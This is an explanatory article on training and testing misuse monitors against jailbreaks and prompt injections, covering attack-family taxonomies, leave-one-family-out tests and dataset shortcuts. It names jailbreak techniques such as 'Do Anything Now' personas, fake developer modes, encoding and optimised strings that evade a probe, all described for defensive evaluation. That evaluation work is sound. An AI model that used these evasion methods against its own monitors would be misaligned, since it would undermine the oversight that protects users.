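# Training misuse monitors on known attacks and testing them on new ones

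## Misuse monitors, attack families and the two uses of attack data

A misuse monitor reads an AI model's traffic and flags likely harmful use, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Developers also train the model itself to refuse such requests, but users get around that training with jailbreaks, which phrase or package a request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the monitors on the company's Claude Fable 5 language model as smaller AI systems that block a response when either the request or the output looks potentially harmful.

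Most misuse monitors are classifiers trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless. The harmful examples come from known attacks, but attackers keep finding new ones. A developer therefore has to use a limited set of known attacks both to train a monitor that can detect new ones and to test whether it does.

### Where a monitor can sit

An input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers. An output classifier reads the response, and can catch a harmful answer whatever the prompt looked like. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got a harmful request past Anthropic's input classifier by scattering its pieces through a long stretch of innocent code. Other attackers had the model answer in harmless-sounding substitute words, which meant little to a classifier that saw only the answer. An exchange classifier addresses both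 attacks by reading the response together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, but it is imprecise because it rests on only two vulnerabilities. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

The main reason to monitor a model's internal activations is low cost. Activations are the numbers a language model computes at each layer as it processes text, and an activation probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes they built to detect requests to Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. They point out that monitoring with a second language model of comparable ability could double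 the cost of serving a request, whereas the first model has already computed the activations a probe needs.

Developers often combine these positions. In a cascade, a monitor that needs little compute reads everything and passes only the suspicious cases to one that needs more. In one of the cascades that Cunningham and colleagues built, about a tenth of the traffic reached the second stage. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Fable 5 also uses a cascade, in which a screen on the activations sends whatever it flags to a classifier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that family of models, adds automated systems that look for patterns across conversations that would not be visible at any single moment. A monitor can also be a general language model instructed to judge the text. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared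 33 systems, including both such models and specialised classifiers.

### Attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that share a technique, even if the attackers have different harmful goals. Role-play attacks set up a persona or a fiction in which the harmful answer would be in character. Obfuscation attacks disguise a request by encoding it or translating it into a language that the model handles poorly. Multi-turn attacks begin innocently and escalate over several messages, so that no single message looks very suspicious. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in a document or web page that the model reads for a user, who may not know the instruction is there.

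Researchers have not settled on one list of attack families. Waibl and colleagues sort 13 techniques under three headings, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) list seven types in their survey, *SoK*, and Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, test monitors on twelve families. Attackers also have a reason to keep developing new techniques, because disguising a request can make the model's answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions. It got 74.2% right when they asked plainly, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

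The breadth of a training set of attacks is the number of different families in it, and its depth is the number and variety of examples within each family. The benchmark by Waibl and colleagues is a test set, but it shows how the two multiply. They put 720 plain requests, 100 of them harmless, through nine generation slots that together cover the 13 techniques, and ended with 6,406 prompts. Adding techniques would have increased the breadth, and adding requests would have increased the depth. The number of examples is a poor guide to depth. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the attacks in one file that looked widely varied all carried the same underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end, so they rebuilt the set with 850 distinct requests.

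### Recall, false alarms and AUC

A monitor gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose that a team scores 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, with these invented results:

| Score | Attacks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10 | 150 |
| Below 0.5 | 10 | 800 |

With the threshold at 0.9, the monitor flags 60 of the 100 attacks and 10 of the 1,000 harmless prompts. Its recall, the share of attacks it flags, is 60%, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, is 1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raises recall to 80% and the false-positive rate to 5%, and lowering it to 0.5 raises them to 90% and 20%. Almost all real traffic is harmless, so even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms. At 1%, a million harmless prompts produce 10,000. The final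 system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

AUC summarises the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table's 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts form 100,000 pairs. Each of the 60 attacks in the top row scores higher than 990 harmless prompts and ties with 10. Across all four rows, the attack scores higher in 91,850 pairs, counting each tie as half, so the AUC is about 0.92. Even with this high AUC, the monitor misses 40 of the 100 attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. For this reason, Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting recall at a stated, low false-positive rate, with AUC as a supplement.

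The monitor should be scored on examples it has not trained on. Cross-validation is the usual way to do this with a single pool of examples. In the five-fold version, the team shuffles its 1,100 examples and splits them into five parts, each with 20 attacks and 200 harmless prompts. It trains on four parts, scores the fifth, and rotates until every example has a score from a monitor that was not trained on it. But the shuffle spreads each attack family across the five parts. If ten of the attacks are role-play, the team trains on about eight of them in a typical round and tests on the other two. Cross-validation therefore measures how well the monitor performs on further attacks from families it has trained on.

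### Teaching and measuring with the same attacks

A team can use a known attack to train a monitor or to test it. An attack used for training can't fairly test the monitor, because a good score may only reflect memory of that example. Using an attack to choose between versions of a monitor counts as training too. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set. Often, another of the 100 versions did much better on the test set. If they had chosen that version, they would have reported a lower error, but partly because of luck with those test prompts.

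In their data, no prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and three kinds of attack appear only in the test set. The first places a harmful request in a very long prompt full of code, the second applies existing jailbreak techniques to harmful requests, and the third uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite each harmful request as a natural part of a narrative. The probe they selected missed 8.58% of plain attacks, 3.03% of the long prompts, 2.41% of the jailbreaks and 42.46% of the narrative rewrites. A test on plain attacks alone would not have revealed the high miss rate on narrative rewrites.

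Novelty may not fully explain that figure. The jailbreaks were also absent from training, yet the probe caught them more often than it caught plain attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which monitored using only a written instruction, also missed more of the narrative rewrites (20.65%) than of the plain attacks (8.58%). Its comparison with the probe is rough because it flagged harmless security questions about twice as often. Some attacks are harder to detect than others, so a poor result on a held-out family (a known family that the team keeps out of training to stand in for a new one) doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity.

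Developers differ in whether they use machine-written attacks for training or measurement. The Google team kept its attacks for measurement. SC Media reports that Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers on attacks from its own automated red-teamers, which are systems that generate attacks for testing. OpenAI used attacks for both purposes. In one evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data. The evaluation covers the model's own refusals, without the production monitors, but the same method could be used to test monitors. Holding out an attacker model does less to ensure that the test attacks are new than holding out an attack family, since two attacker models can both produce role-play attacks.

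Old attacks still have some value as tests after a developer has trained against them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes rerunning the jailbreaks from earlier testing periods alongside a new wave of red-teaming. The rerun checks that old vulnerabilities are still fixed, but only the new red-teaming tests for undiscovered ones.

Reserving whole kinds of attack for testing has a history in image recognition, where an attack is a distortion that makes a classifier mislabel a picture. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, reserved six attacks, four of them new, including simulated fog and snow, and advised other researchers not to train on them when using the benchmark. The standard defence at the time was to train on images in which every pixel had changed by at most a small amount. When the researchers trained with larger changes of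 this type, the defence's score against that same attack rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but its average over the six reserved attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. (A score of 100 matches a reference model trained against the attack in question.) Training on two known attacks instead of one raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9 and took twice the computation. Because these results come from image networks of 2019, they are more useful as a warning about testing on familiar attacks than as a forecast for monitors that read language.

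### Three kinds of novelty

"New attack" can mean several things, and each is tested differently. The least novel kind is a new example of a known family, such as a role-play attack with a different character and request. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding. The 99% figure covers only a technique the classifier was trained to catch, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would catch techniques outside its training data.

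A new family uses such a technique. Holding out a known family simulates this situation imperfectly, because the team already knows that family and may have built the monitor with it in mind.

The hardest case is an attack designed against the specific monitor being tested. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) gave a simulated attacker full access to an activation probe that detects prompt injections. The attacker searched for a string of characters that would lower the probe's score while the model still obeyed the injected instruction. At a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate, the string reduced the probe's recall from 1.00 to 0.48. It barely affected a separate text classifier, whose recall fell from 0.625 to 0.600. The attack was new because it was fitted to one probe, and an attack family collected before that probe existed cannot reproduce that fit.

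In practice the categories overlap. For example, the scattered-code attacks on Anthropic's older classifiers came from people probing those classifiers, but other attackers can copy the technique.

### A team with ten families

Suppose a team has plenty of examples from each of the ten attack families it knows. It can train a monitor on all ten, holding out a few examples from each family for testing. If the monitor catches 95% of the held-out examples, the team knows how well it detects new examples of those ten families. But the team can't test the monitor on an unfamiliar family, because it used every family it knows in training.

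Or the team can train on eight families and keep two out. Suppose this monitor catches 95% of fresh attacks from its eight families and 60% of attacks from the other two. The 60% is the only evidence in either plan about techniques missing from the training data. But if all ten families are equally common among real attacks, the eight-family monitor catches 88% of them (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60). That lets through seven more attacks in every hundred than training on all ten would, and those seven use techniques the team already had examples of.

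The 60% is also uncertain because it averages only two families. There are 45 ways to pick two families from ten, and another pair might have given a different figure. If this pair scored 90% and 30%, the average is far from both. Holding out each family in turn and training on the other nine would give ten results instead of two. The team could also measure with the eight-family monitor and release one trained on all ten, but then the 60% would describe a monitor that is never used in service. All of these numbers depend on how the team divided attacks into families. If one of the two held-out families is a close variant of one of the eight, the monitor has in effect trained on it, and 60% overstates its performance on new attacks.

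## Sorting known attacks into families

How a team groups attacks into families determines whether a held-out family has a close variant in the training data. If the team treats asking a model to play a criminal and asking it to play an AI without rules as two families, it may hold out one and train on the other. Putting both in a single role-play family prevents this.

Lists of attack families often count closely related attacks as separate families. The twelve families that Tehabsim and colleagues use include three versions of one method, which rewrites a request to make it more persuasive. Each version uses a different generator. Two other families both use an attacker model to refine a prompt. Counting each group of related families once would leave nine.

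Some very good results are also hard to interpret because the attack families may be closely related. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it. The detector was trained on three of four attack families at a time and caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the fourth, with no false alarms. The families are named after the tool or paper behind their attacks, which doesn't show how much the prompts differ, and all four have the same goal. The result could mean that the detector generalises very well or that the families are very similar.

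### Five ways to group attacks

A team can group its attacks in at least five ways, and each leads to a different test.

| Group by | What a held-out test measures | What may still be in training |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Detection of an unfamiliar way round the safeguards | The same harmful requests |
| Harmful topic | Detection of an unfamiliar kind of harm | The same techniques |
| Source dataset | Detection of attacks from another collection | Copies of the same prompts |
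| Method of production | Detection of attacks made by another process | The same techniques and requests |
| Closeness in embedding space | Detection of text unlike the training text | The same technique on another topic |

Grouping attacks by technique is the best way to test how a monitor will handle a new kind of jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) treats technique and topic as separate dimensions, because an attacker can use one technique for many kinds of harm. Its taxonomy has four families of technique, divided into eight categories and 17 specific mechanisms. Holding out a topic would instead show whether a monitor trained on requests about hacking and fraud also flags requests about biological weapons. That is useful to know, but it reveals little about new techniques if the monitor has trained on all the techniques in the test.

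Even a split by technique can leak information through the underlying requests. Waibl and colleagues disguised the same 720 requests in many ways. If a team trained a monitor on all but one of these disguises and tested it on the last, every request in the test would also be in the training data, so the monitor might recognise the request rather than the attack. The team can prevent this by also dividing the requests between training and test.

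Grouping attacks by dataset works only if the datasets don't overlap. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a detector trained on a public dataset called Jailbreak Classification and tested on 200 prompts, half of them jailbreaks, from another called In the Wild Jailbreak Prompts. The jailbreaks in the first dataset came from the second, though the paper calls the two distinct. Some of the test jailbreaks could therefore also have been in the training data, and ruling that out would require comparing the prompts.

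How an attacker produced a prompt is separate from what the prompt does. Xu and colleagues mix the two in their seven types. One type covers attacks that another language model writes, and another covers attacks that unfold over several turns, so a multi-turn attack written by a language model fits both. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overlap by listing production methods separately and classifying each one by the prompts it produces. For example, GCG searches automatically for a string of characters that makes a model comply. The paper places it under obfuscation because the string gets past input filters.

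Recording how each attack was made is still useful, because generators can leave traces in their text. In an early run of their benchmark, Waibl and colleagues found that a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful requests, well ahead of the other systems. Another Mistral model had written some of those requests. After the researchers paraphrased the 380 machine-written ones, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. They concluded that it had partly been recognising the style of a related model. If one model writes all of a team's attacks, a monitor could learn that model's style too. Holding out a technique wouldn't expose the problem, because the held-out attacks would share the style.

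The last option, clustering attacks by their embeddings, needs no human labels. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content tend to get similar numbers. A team can then hold out a whole cluster for testing. But the clusters depend on the embedding model and may follow topic more closely than technique, so two role-play attacks about different crimes may end up far apart. Embeddings are probably more useful as a check on human labels. If a held-out attack's nearest neighbours are in a training family, the two families may be related.

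### What two taxonomies include and leave out

Waibl and colleagues grouped attacks under three headings, based on how they generated the attacks. Obfuscation has six techniques, including encoding, rare languages and pictures of words made from typed characters (ASCII art). Psychological techniques include personas, false authority and stories within stories. The third heading has two techniques that place the harmful request among harmless questions and answers.

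These headings are too broad to serve as attack families. The median system caught 11.6% of attacks using ASCII art and 96.0% of requests buried in a data format such as JSON, yet both count as obfuscation. The five psychological techniques share a single result, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a system that catches attacks using personas also catches those using false authority.

The taxonomy leaves out multi-turn attacks, attacks on AI agents, and prompts optimised against a particular model, although it includes fixed examples of what such optimised prompts look like. The researchers wanted to test monitors on attacks that don't depend on the target model. That is sensible for comparing products, but a team that copied the list would have no family for the methods that some of the most capable attackers use.

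Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, group attacks by the mechanism that gets past the safeguards. Their seven families are:

- impersonation and fiction
- privilege escalation, such as telling the model that it is in an unrestricted "developer" mode
- persuasion
- cognitive overload, which distracts the model with a complicated task
- encoding and obfuscation
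- conflicting goals, such as an order never to refuse
- data poisoning, which here means filling the conversation with misleading examples or escalating gradually

Each family divides into narrower techniques, some of which divide again. The researchers refined the scheme during an exercise in which 48 master's students attacked an Italian language model, and then labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand. The scheme covers multi-turn attacks, but the students lacked the time and computing resources to optimise prompts automatically. The researchers put the 51 conversations that relied on ready-made triggers from earlier optimisation research in a separate "automatic" category, which had the highest success rate (23.5%). The families do not include harmful topics, so a team would have to add those labels itself.

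A team that takes its families from the names in research papers can also split one attack into several families or put several techniques in one. Iyer and colleagues collected attacks from 932 papers and found GCG under 29 names, as well as 60 categories that each contained ten or more distinct techniques.

### Attacks that combine techniques

Most of the 1,364 conversations that Giarrusso and colleagues labelled use more than one technique. Impersonation appears in 696 of them and conflicting goals in 624. The "Do Anything Now" prompts combine the two by using a fictional persona that has orders to ignore the rules.

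Maple et al. and Xu et al. both assign a combined attack to one category according to its dominant mechanism. This avoids double counting, but it can spoil a held-out test. If "Do Anything Now" prompts count as conflicting goals, they remain in training when the team holds out impersonation, and the monitor still trains on many fictional personas. A stricter rule is to remove every attack that uses the held-out technique from training, but this can remove much of the data. Holding out impersonation in the Italian data would remove 51% of the conversations.

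Combined attacks also complicate the test set, because a monitor may catch one by recognising the part it was trained on. Waibl and colleagues ran a second set of attacks, some of which combine several components, such as an encoding and a fictional setting, in one prompt. The median specialised detector caught 58.9% of attacks with one component and 78.8% of those with three or more. But its false-positive rate on a harmless request given the same treatment also rose, from 51.7% to 76.6%. The extra components seem to have made the detectors more likely to flag any prompt, without making them much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The set uses only ten harmful requests and one harmless one, so the exact figures may differ for other requests. The results are still a good reason to score attacks that use only the held-out technique separately from attacks that add a familiar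 one.

### A held-out test on five types of jailbreak

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) held out whole types of jailbreak and caught 92% to 100% of the held-out jailbreaks. Their main source was the In the Wild collection, which supplied 1,405 jailbreaks and 13,735 harmless prompts. A second source added 78 jailbreaks and no harmless prompts.

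The researchers labelled some of the jailbreaks by hand, using a scheme of 15 types in four parent groups. They trained classifiers to recognise each type and used them to label the remaining jailbreaks. The detector was BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters, which they trained further to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. They left one type out of training at a time and tested the detector on that type. Only five types had enough examples for this test.

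| Held-out type | Parent group | Hand-labelled examples | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character role-play | Pretending | 112 | 0.96 |
| Superior model | Privilege escalation | 38 | 1.00 |
| Sudo mode | Privilege escalation | 22 | 1.00 |
| Simulated jailbreaking | Privilege escalation | 34 | 0.96 |
| Ethical appeal | Ethical appeal | 10 | 0.92 |

The AUC was 0.99 or 1.00 for every type. Recall averaged 0.968 over the five held-out types and 0.983 over 30 ordinary random splits, in which every type could appear in both training and test. Leaving a type out of training therefore seems to have reduced recall very little.

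However, three of the five types belong to the same parent group. The paper describes two of them, "superior model" and "simulated jailbreaking", the same way, as prompts that instruct the model to behave as a superior model. When the researchers held out one of the three types, the other two stayed in training, and the researchers acknowledge that this raised the scores. The role-play test may have had a similar problem. Giarrusso and colleagues count a "superior AI" persona as a kind of role-play, so under their taxonomy, the training data for that test also included a type closely related to the one held out.

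Ethical appeals, which give the model a moral argument for breaking its rules, did not clearly resemble any attack type in the training set, and the detector had the lowest recall on them. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the detector is less likely to catch a strategy the more distinct it is. This is plausible, but only one of the five types was clearly distinct. The size of the training set also varied. The researchers note that holding out role-play, the most common type, left the fewest jailbreaks to train on. Holding out all three privilege-escalation types together would have tested their conclusion better.

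The labels are another weakness. The classifiers that assigned most of them were more than 80% accurate for each type, but that is easy to achieve for a rare type. Only ten of the hand-labelled prompts were ethical appeals, so a classifier that never used that label would have been right on more than 90% of the hand-labelled prompts. If a classifier misses a role-play prompt, that prompt stays in training during the role-play test, and if it wrongly labels another prompt as role-play, that prompt enters the test. Larger models can struggle too. When Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 their taxonomy and asked it to name the techniques in successful attacks, it found on average only 26% of the families that the human annotators had marked.

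The jailbreaks may also have had a lot in common across types. In the random splits, a much simpler model that used only weighted word counts caught 95.7% of them. Common keywords included "OpenAI" and "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now". If such words appear across types, a detector can learn them from four types and use them to catch the fifth, but attackers who invent a new technique have no reason to keep the old vocabulary.

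All the harmless prompts in the paper's list of sources come from the collection that supplied 95% of the jailbreaks, so the detector couldn't do well just by telling two datasets apart. But the results don't show how many false alarms it would raise on other traffic. Waibl and colleagues used the jailbreaks from this collection but not its ordinary prompts, because nobody had verified that those were harmless.

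The score of 0.92 for ethical appeals is probably the best guide to the detector's performance on an unfamiliar technique, although it comes from the attack type with the least reliable labels. The two perfect scores mostly show that the detector recognises attacks related to those it was trained on.

### A procedure for grouping attacks

A team can avoid many of these problems by settling its groups before it trains anything. Suppose that it has 520 attacks in eight folders (an invented example):

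| Folder | Attacks | Technique | Topic | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal personas | 90 | Role-play | Hacking | People |
| "Unrestricted AI" personas | 70 | Role-play | Drugs | People |
| Screenplays | 40 | Fiction | Weapons | Language model |
| Base64 code | 60 | Encoding | Hacking | Script |
| Digits in place of letters | 50 | Encoding | Drugs | Script |
| Zulu translations | 40 | Translation | Weapons | Language model |
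| Instructions hidden in web pages | 75 | Prompt injection | Data theft | People |
| False experts | 95 | Persuasion | Drugs | Language model |

The team labels each attack separately by technique and by topic, and also notes where it came from and how it was made. Here, only the prompt injections are about data theft, so if the monitor did badly on them, the team couldn't tell whether the technique or the topic was the cause. The team therefore rewrites about half of the injections to ask for help with hacking instead.

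Two folders belong in the same family if an attacker could get from one to the other by changing details and keeping the method. The two sets of personas clearly do, and the team adds the screenplays, which also rely on fiction, to make a role-play family of 200. It combines the two encodings and the translations into an obfuscation family of 150. The second merger is debatable because a Zulu sentence looks nothing like a line of code. Merging is safer for a held-out test because it keeps attacks that may be related to the held-out ones out of training, but it leaves fewer families to test and removes more training data each time one is held out. A team should expect to merge often. Iyer and colleagues estimate that only about 18% of newly reported attacks add something new to their taxonomy, though their automated search may have missed obscure ones.

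**The team removes near-duplicates across groups.** A text comparison shows that 20 of the false-expert prompts are copies of criminal personas with one sentence added. Deleting them leaves 75 persuasion attacks and 500 attacks in total. A text search can't match a Base64 prompt with its plain version, so the team also compares the original requests and finds 30 that appear both in Base64 and in the personas. When it holds out obfuscation, it trains without the personas that use those requests. Altered copies of a prompt should also always stay in the same group as the original. Hawkins and colleagues, for example, enlarged their data by translating prompts into Spanish and back and then replacing words with synonyms.

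Some attacks combine families without being duplicates. In 25 of the role-play screenplays, the attack also uses persuasion by having a false expert vouch for the request. The team leaves these out of training whenever it holds out either family, and scores them separately.

**Check that labellers agree.** A second person labels 100 random attacks without seeing the first person's labels, and the two agree on the family for 88 of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Suppose that each person put 40% of the attacks in role-play, 30% in obfuscation and 15% in each of the other two. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 29.5% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.15²). Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the labellers achieved:

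(0.88 − 0.295) / (1 − 0.295) ≈ 0.83

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Iyer and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.70 for the narrowest categories in their much larger taxonomy. The team also looks at the 12 disagreements. If most of them are between role-play and persuasion, the team should define those two families more clearly or merge them.

The team writes down its four families, its rule for combined attacks and the family of every prompt before it trains a monitor. Held-out tests on the original eight folders would probably give higher scores, because most folders share a family with another folder that would stay in the training data. A team that had seen both sets of results could easily persuade itself that the grouping with the higher scores was the more natural one. If the team later finds a good reason to change the families, it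 can repeat the whole test and report the old and new results together.

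## Running a leave-one-family-out test

A team that has sorted its attacks into four families can train four monitors, leaving a different family out of each monitor's training data, and test each monitor on the family left out. This leave-one-family-out test also works with whole datasets in place of families. Datasets are easier to hold out because every prompt is already labeled with its source.

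### The procedure

The test needs attacks from several families and harmless prompts from several sources. For each family k, the team:

1. sets aside family k, any attack that combines it with another family, and one source of harmless prompts
2. trains candidate monitors on the remaining data, and uses only that data to choose between them and set the threshold
3. scores family k and the held-out harmless source with the chosen monitor
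4. records the recall and the false-positive rate

The recall for family k is

Rₖ = (1 / nₖ) × Σ 1[s₋ₖ(x) > t₋ₖ]

Here nₖ is the number of attacks in family k, and the sum runs over those attacks. The monitor trained without family k gives attack x the score s₋ₖ(x), and t₋ₖ is that monitor's threshold. The bracket is 1 if the score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Applying the same formula to the held-out harmless prompts gives the false-positive rate. The team should publish the result for every family along with the number of attacks behind it, because the average can be good even when the monitor misses almost every attack in one family.

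To separate unfamiliarity from plain difficulty, the team can score the held-out family with a second monitor that has trained on other examples of it. Suppose recall on held-out role-play is 70%. If the second monitor reaches 72%, role-play is hard for this kind of monitor even after training on it. If it reaches 98%, most of the misses come from unfamiliarity. The two monitors should train on the same number of attacks, because holding out a family also shrinks the training set. In the last section's example, role-play makes up 200 of the 500 attacks, so holding it out removes 40% of the attack data, while holding out persuasion removes 15%. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports both measurements for seven attack families, using 4,047 recorded sessions of AI agents.

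Step 2 is the easiest to get wrong. Any monitor has settings that someone must choose, such as which layer of the language model a probe reads. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes three ways to choose settings for a classifier that has to work on an unfamiliar kind of data. The first is to hold out some examples from every training group and pick the settings that do best on them, which favours monitors that are good at familiar attacks. The second is to run a smaller leave-one-out test within the training data, which favours monitors that cope with unfamiliar attacks. The third is to pick the settings that do best on the test group. The paper calls this an "oracle" because nobody has examples of a truly new attack to choose with.

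The inner leave-one-out test fits the purpose best, but it takes many more training runs. With four families and five candidate settings, each held-out family requires 15 inner runs (three remaining families times five settings) and one final run, for a total of 64. That is practical for a probe that trains in minutes, but less so for a large classifier. Reserving one family for choosing settings takes fewer runs, and *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reserves one group in this way. With only four families, however, this would leave two for training.

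### Why harmless prompts need a held-out source too

If the harmless test prompts come from the same sources as the harmless training prompts, the test contains unfamiliar attacks but only familiar kinds of harmless text. The monitor could then catch the held-out attacks by flagging anything that looks unlike its harmless training data. Such a monitor would also flag a lot of ordinary traffic, but the test wouldn't reveal this.

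That may have happened with the system-prompt leakage detector that raised no false alarms in its held-out tests. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* split the harmless prompts for those tests at random between training, validation and test sets. In the paper's other experiments, which mixed attacks into various streams of harmless prompts, the detector's false-positive rate reached 3.4%.

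In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) held out harmless sources as well as attacks. One harmless source was a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. An activation probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of these emails when others from the collection were in its training data, and 17.4% when none were. A random split would have missed nearly all of those false alarms.

Duplicate prompts can undo the separation between training and test data. About 10.5% of the prompts in Fomin's benchmark were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless, so the probes had already trained on some of the harmless text that was supposed to be unfamiliar. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) held out whole collections of harmless prompts along with its attack collections, and removed duplicates within and across datasets.

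### Eighteen datasets, held out one at a time

Fomin's benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. They cover plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions injected into documents, attempts to extract secrets, and ordinary harmless text. After merging one very small dataset into a similar one, Fomin had 17 groups to hold out. Six contain both attacks and harmless prompts, six only attacks, and five only harmless prompts.

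The main monitor was a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, read at the end of the user's message. In ordinary cross-validation its AUC was 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the AUC fell to 0.912. Put another way, the share of attack-harmless pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. In a revised version of the study, Fomin repeated the comparison on three more language models:

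| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The drop ranges from about 8 to 17 points. These probes have almost the same cross-validation scores, so someone using those scores to choose might pick a Qwen probe over the Llama one.

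The loss was also very uneven across datasets. For six of them, Fomin compared the accuracy of the Llama probe (the share of prompts it classified correctly) with and without the rest of the dataset in training:

| Dataset | Contents | Rest of dataset in training | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
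| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. Still, they show why the second measurement is useful. Held-out accuracy was almost the same on Qualifire and Deepset. But Deepset was hard for the probe even when the training data included it, whereas most of the errors on Qualifire appeared only when that dataset was left out of training.

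A held-out result for one language model may not carry over to another. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of an agent's tools, without training on any of them. The probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. A team that moves its probe to a new model should repeat the test.

### How a dataset becomes a shortcut

The simplest way to build a monitor is to train a classifier to separate a dataset of harmful prompts from a dataset of harmless ones. But any difference between the two datasets then predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with harm. For example, the harmful prompts might all be short commands and the harmless ones mostly questions.

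Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes in this way and got at least 98.8% accuracy on further examples from the same two datasets. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in two harmful datasets they had not been trained on. The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones with the same phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites as harmful, depending on the language model and the datasets. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites, the probes correctly classified most of them as harmless.

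Mixing many datasets makes this kind of shortcut less crude, but a probe can still learn one from datasets that are all harmful or all harmless. Every prompt in Mosscap, for example, is an attack, and Fomin gave them all the same system prompt, which tells the model to protect a secret password. A probe can classify all of Mosscap correctly by learning to flag that system prompt, without learning how attackers try to extract a password. This raises the cross-validation score because the Mosscap test prompts have the same system prompt. When Mosscap is held out of training, the probe can't learn this shortcut.

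This can only happen if the activations contain enough information to identify a prompt's source. To check, Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. Its input was the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active on any one prompt. The source is therefore easy to identify, although this alone doesn't prove that the monitor uses it.

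The next step was to look for features whose usefulness depends on a particular dataset. A linear probe gives each feature a coefficient, which is the weight it has in the final score. Fomin compared the coefficients before and after removing a dataset from training:

retention = coefficient without the dataset / coefficient with all datasets

Suppose, hypothetically, that one feature responds to requests to ignore safety rules. Its coefficient is 4.0 when the probe trains on all the datasets and 3.6 when Mosscap is left out. Its retention is therefore 0.9, which means other datasets also support using it as a sign of harm. A second feature responds to any mention of a secret password. Its coefficient drops from 5.0 to 0.5 without Mosscap, a retention of 0.1, because almost all the evidence for using it came from that dataset.

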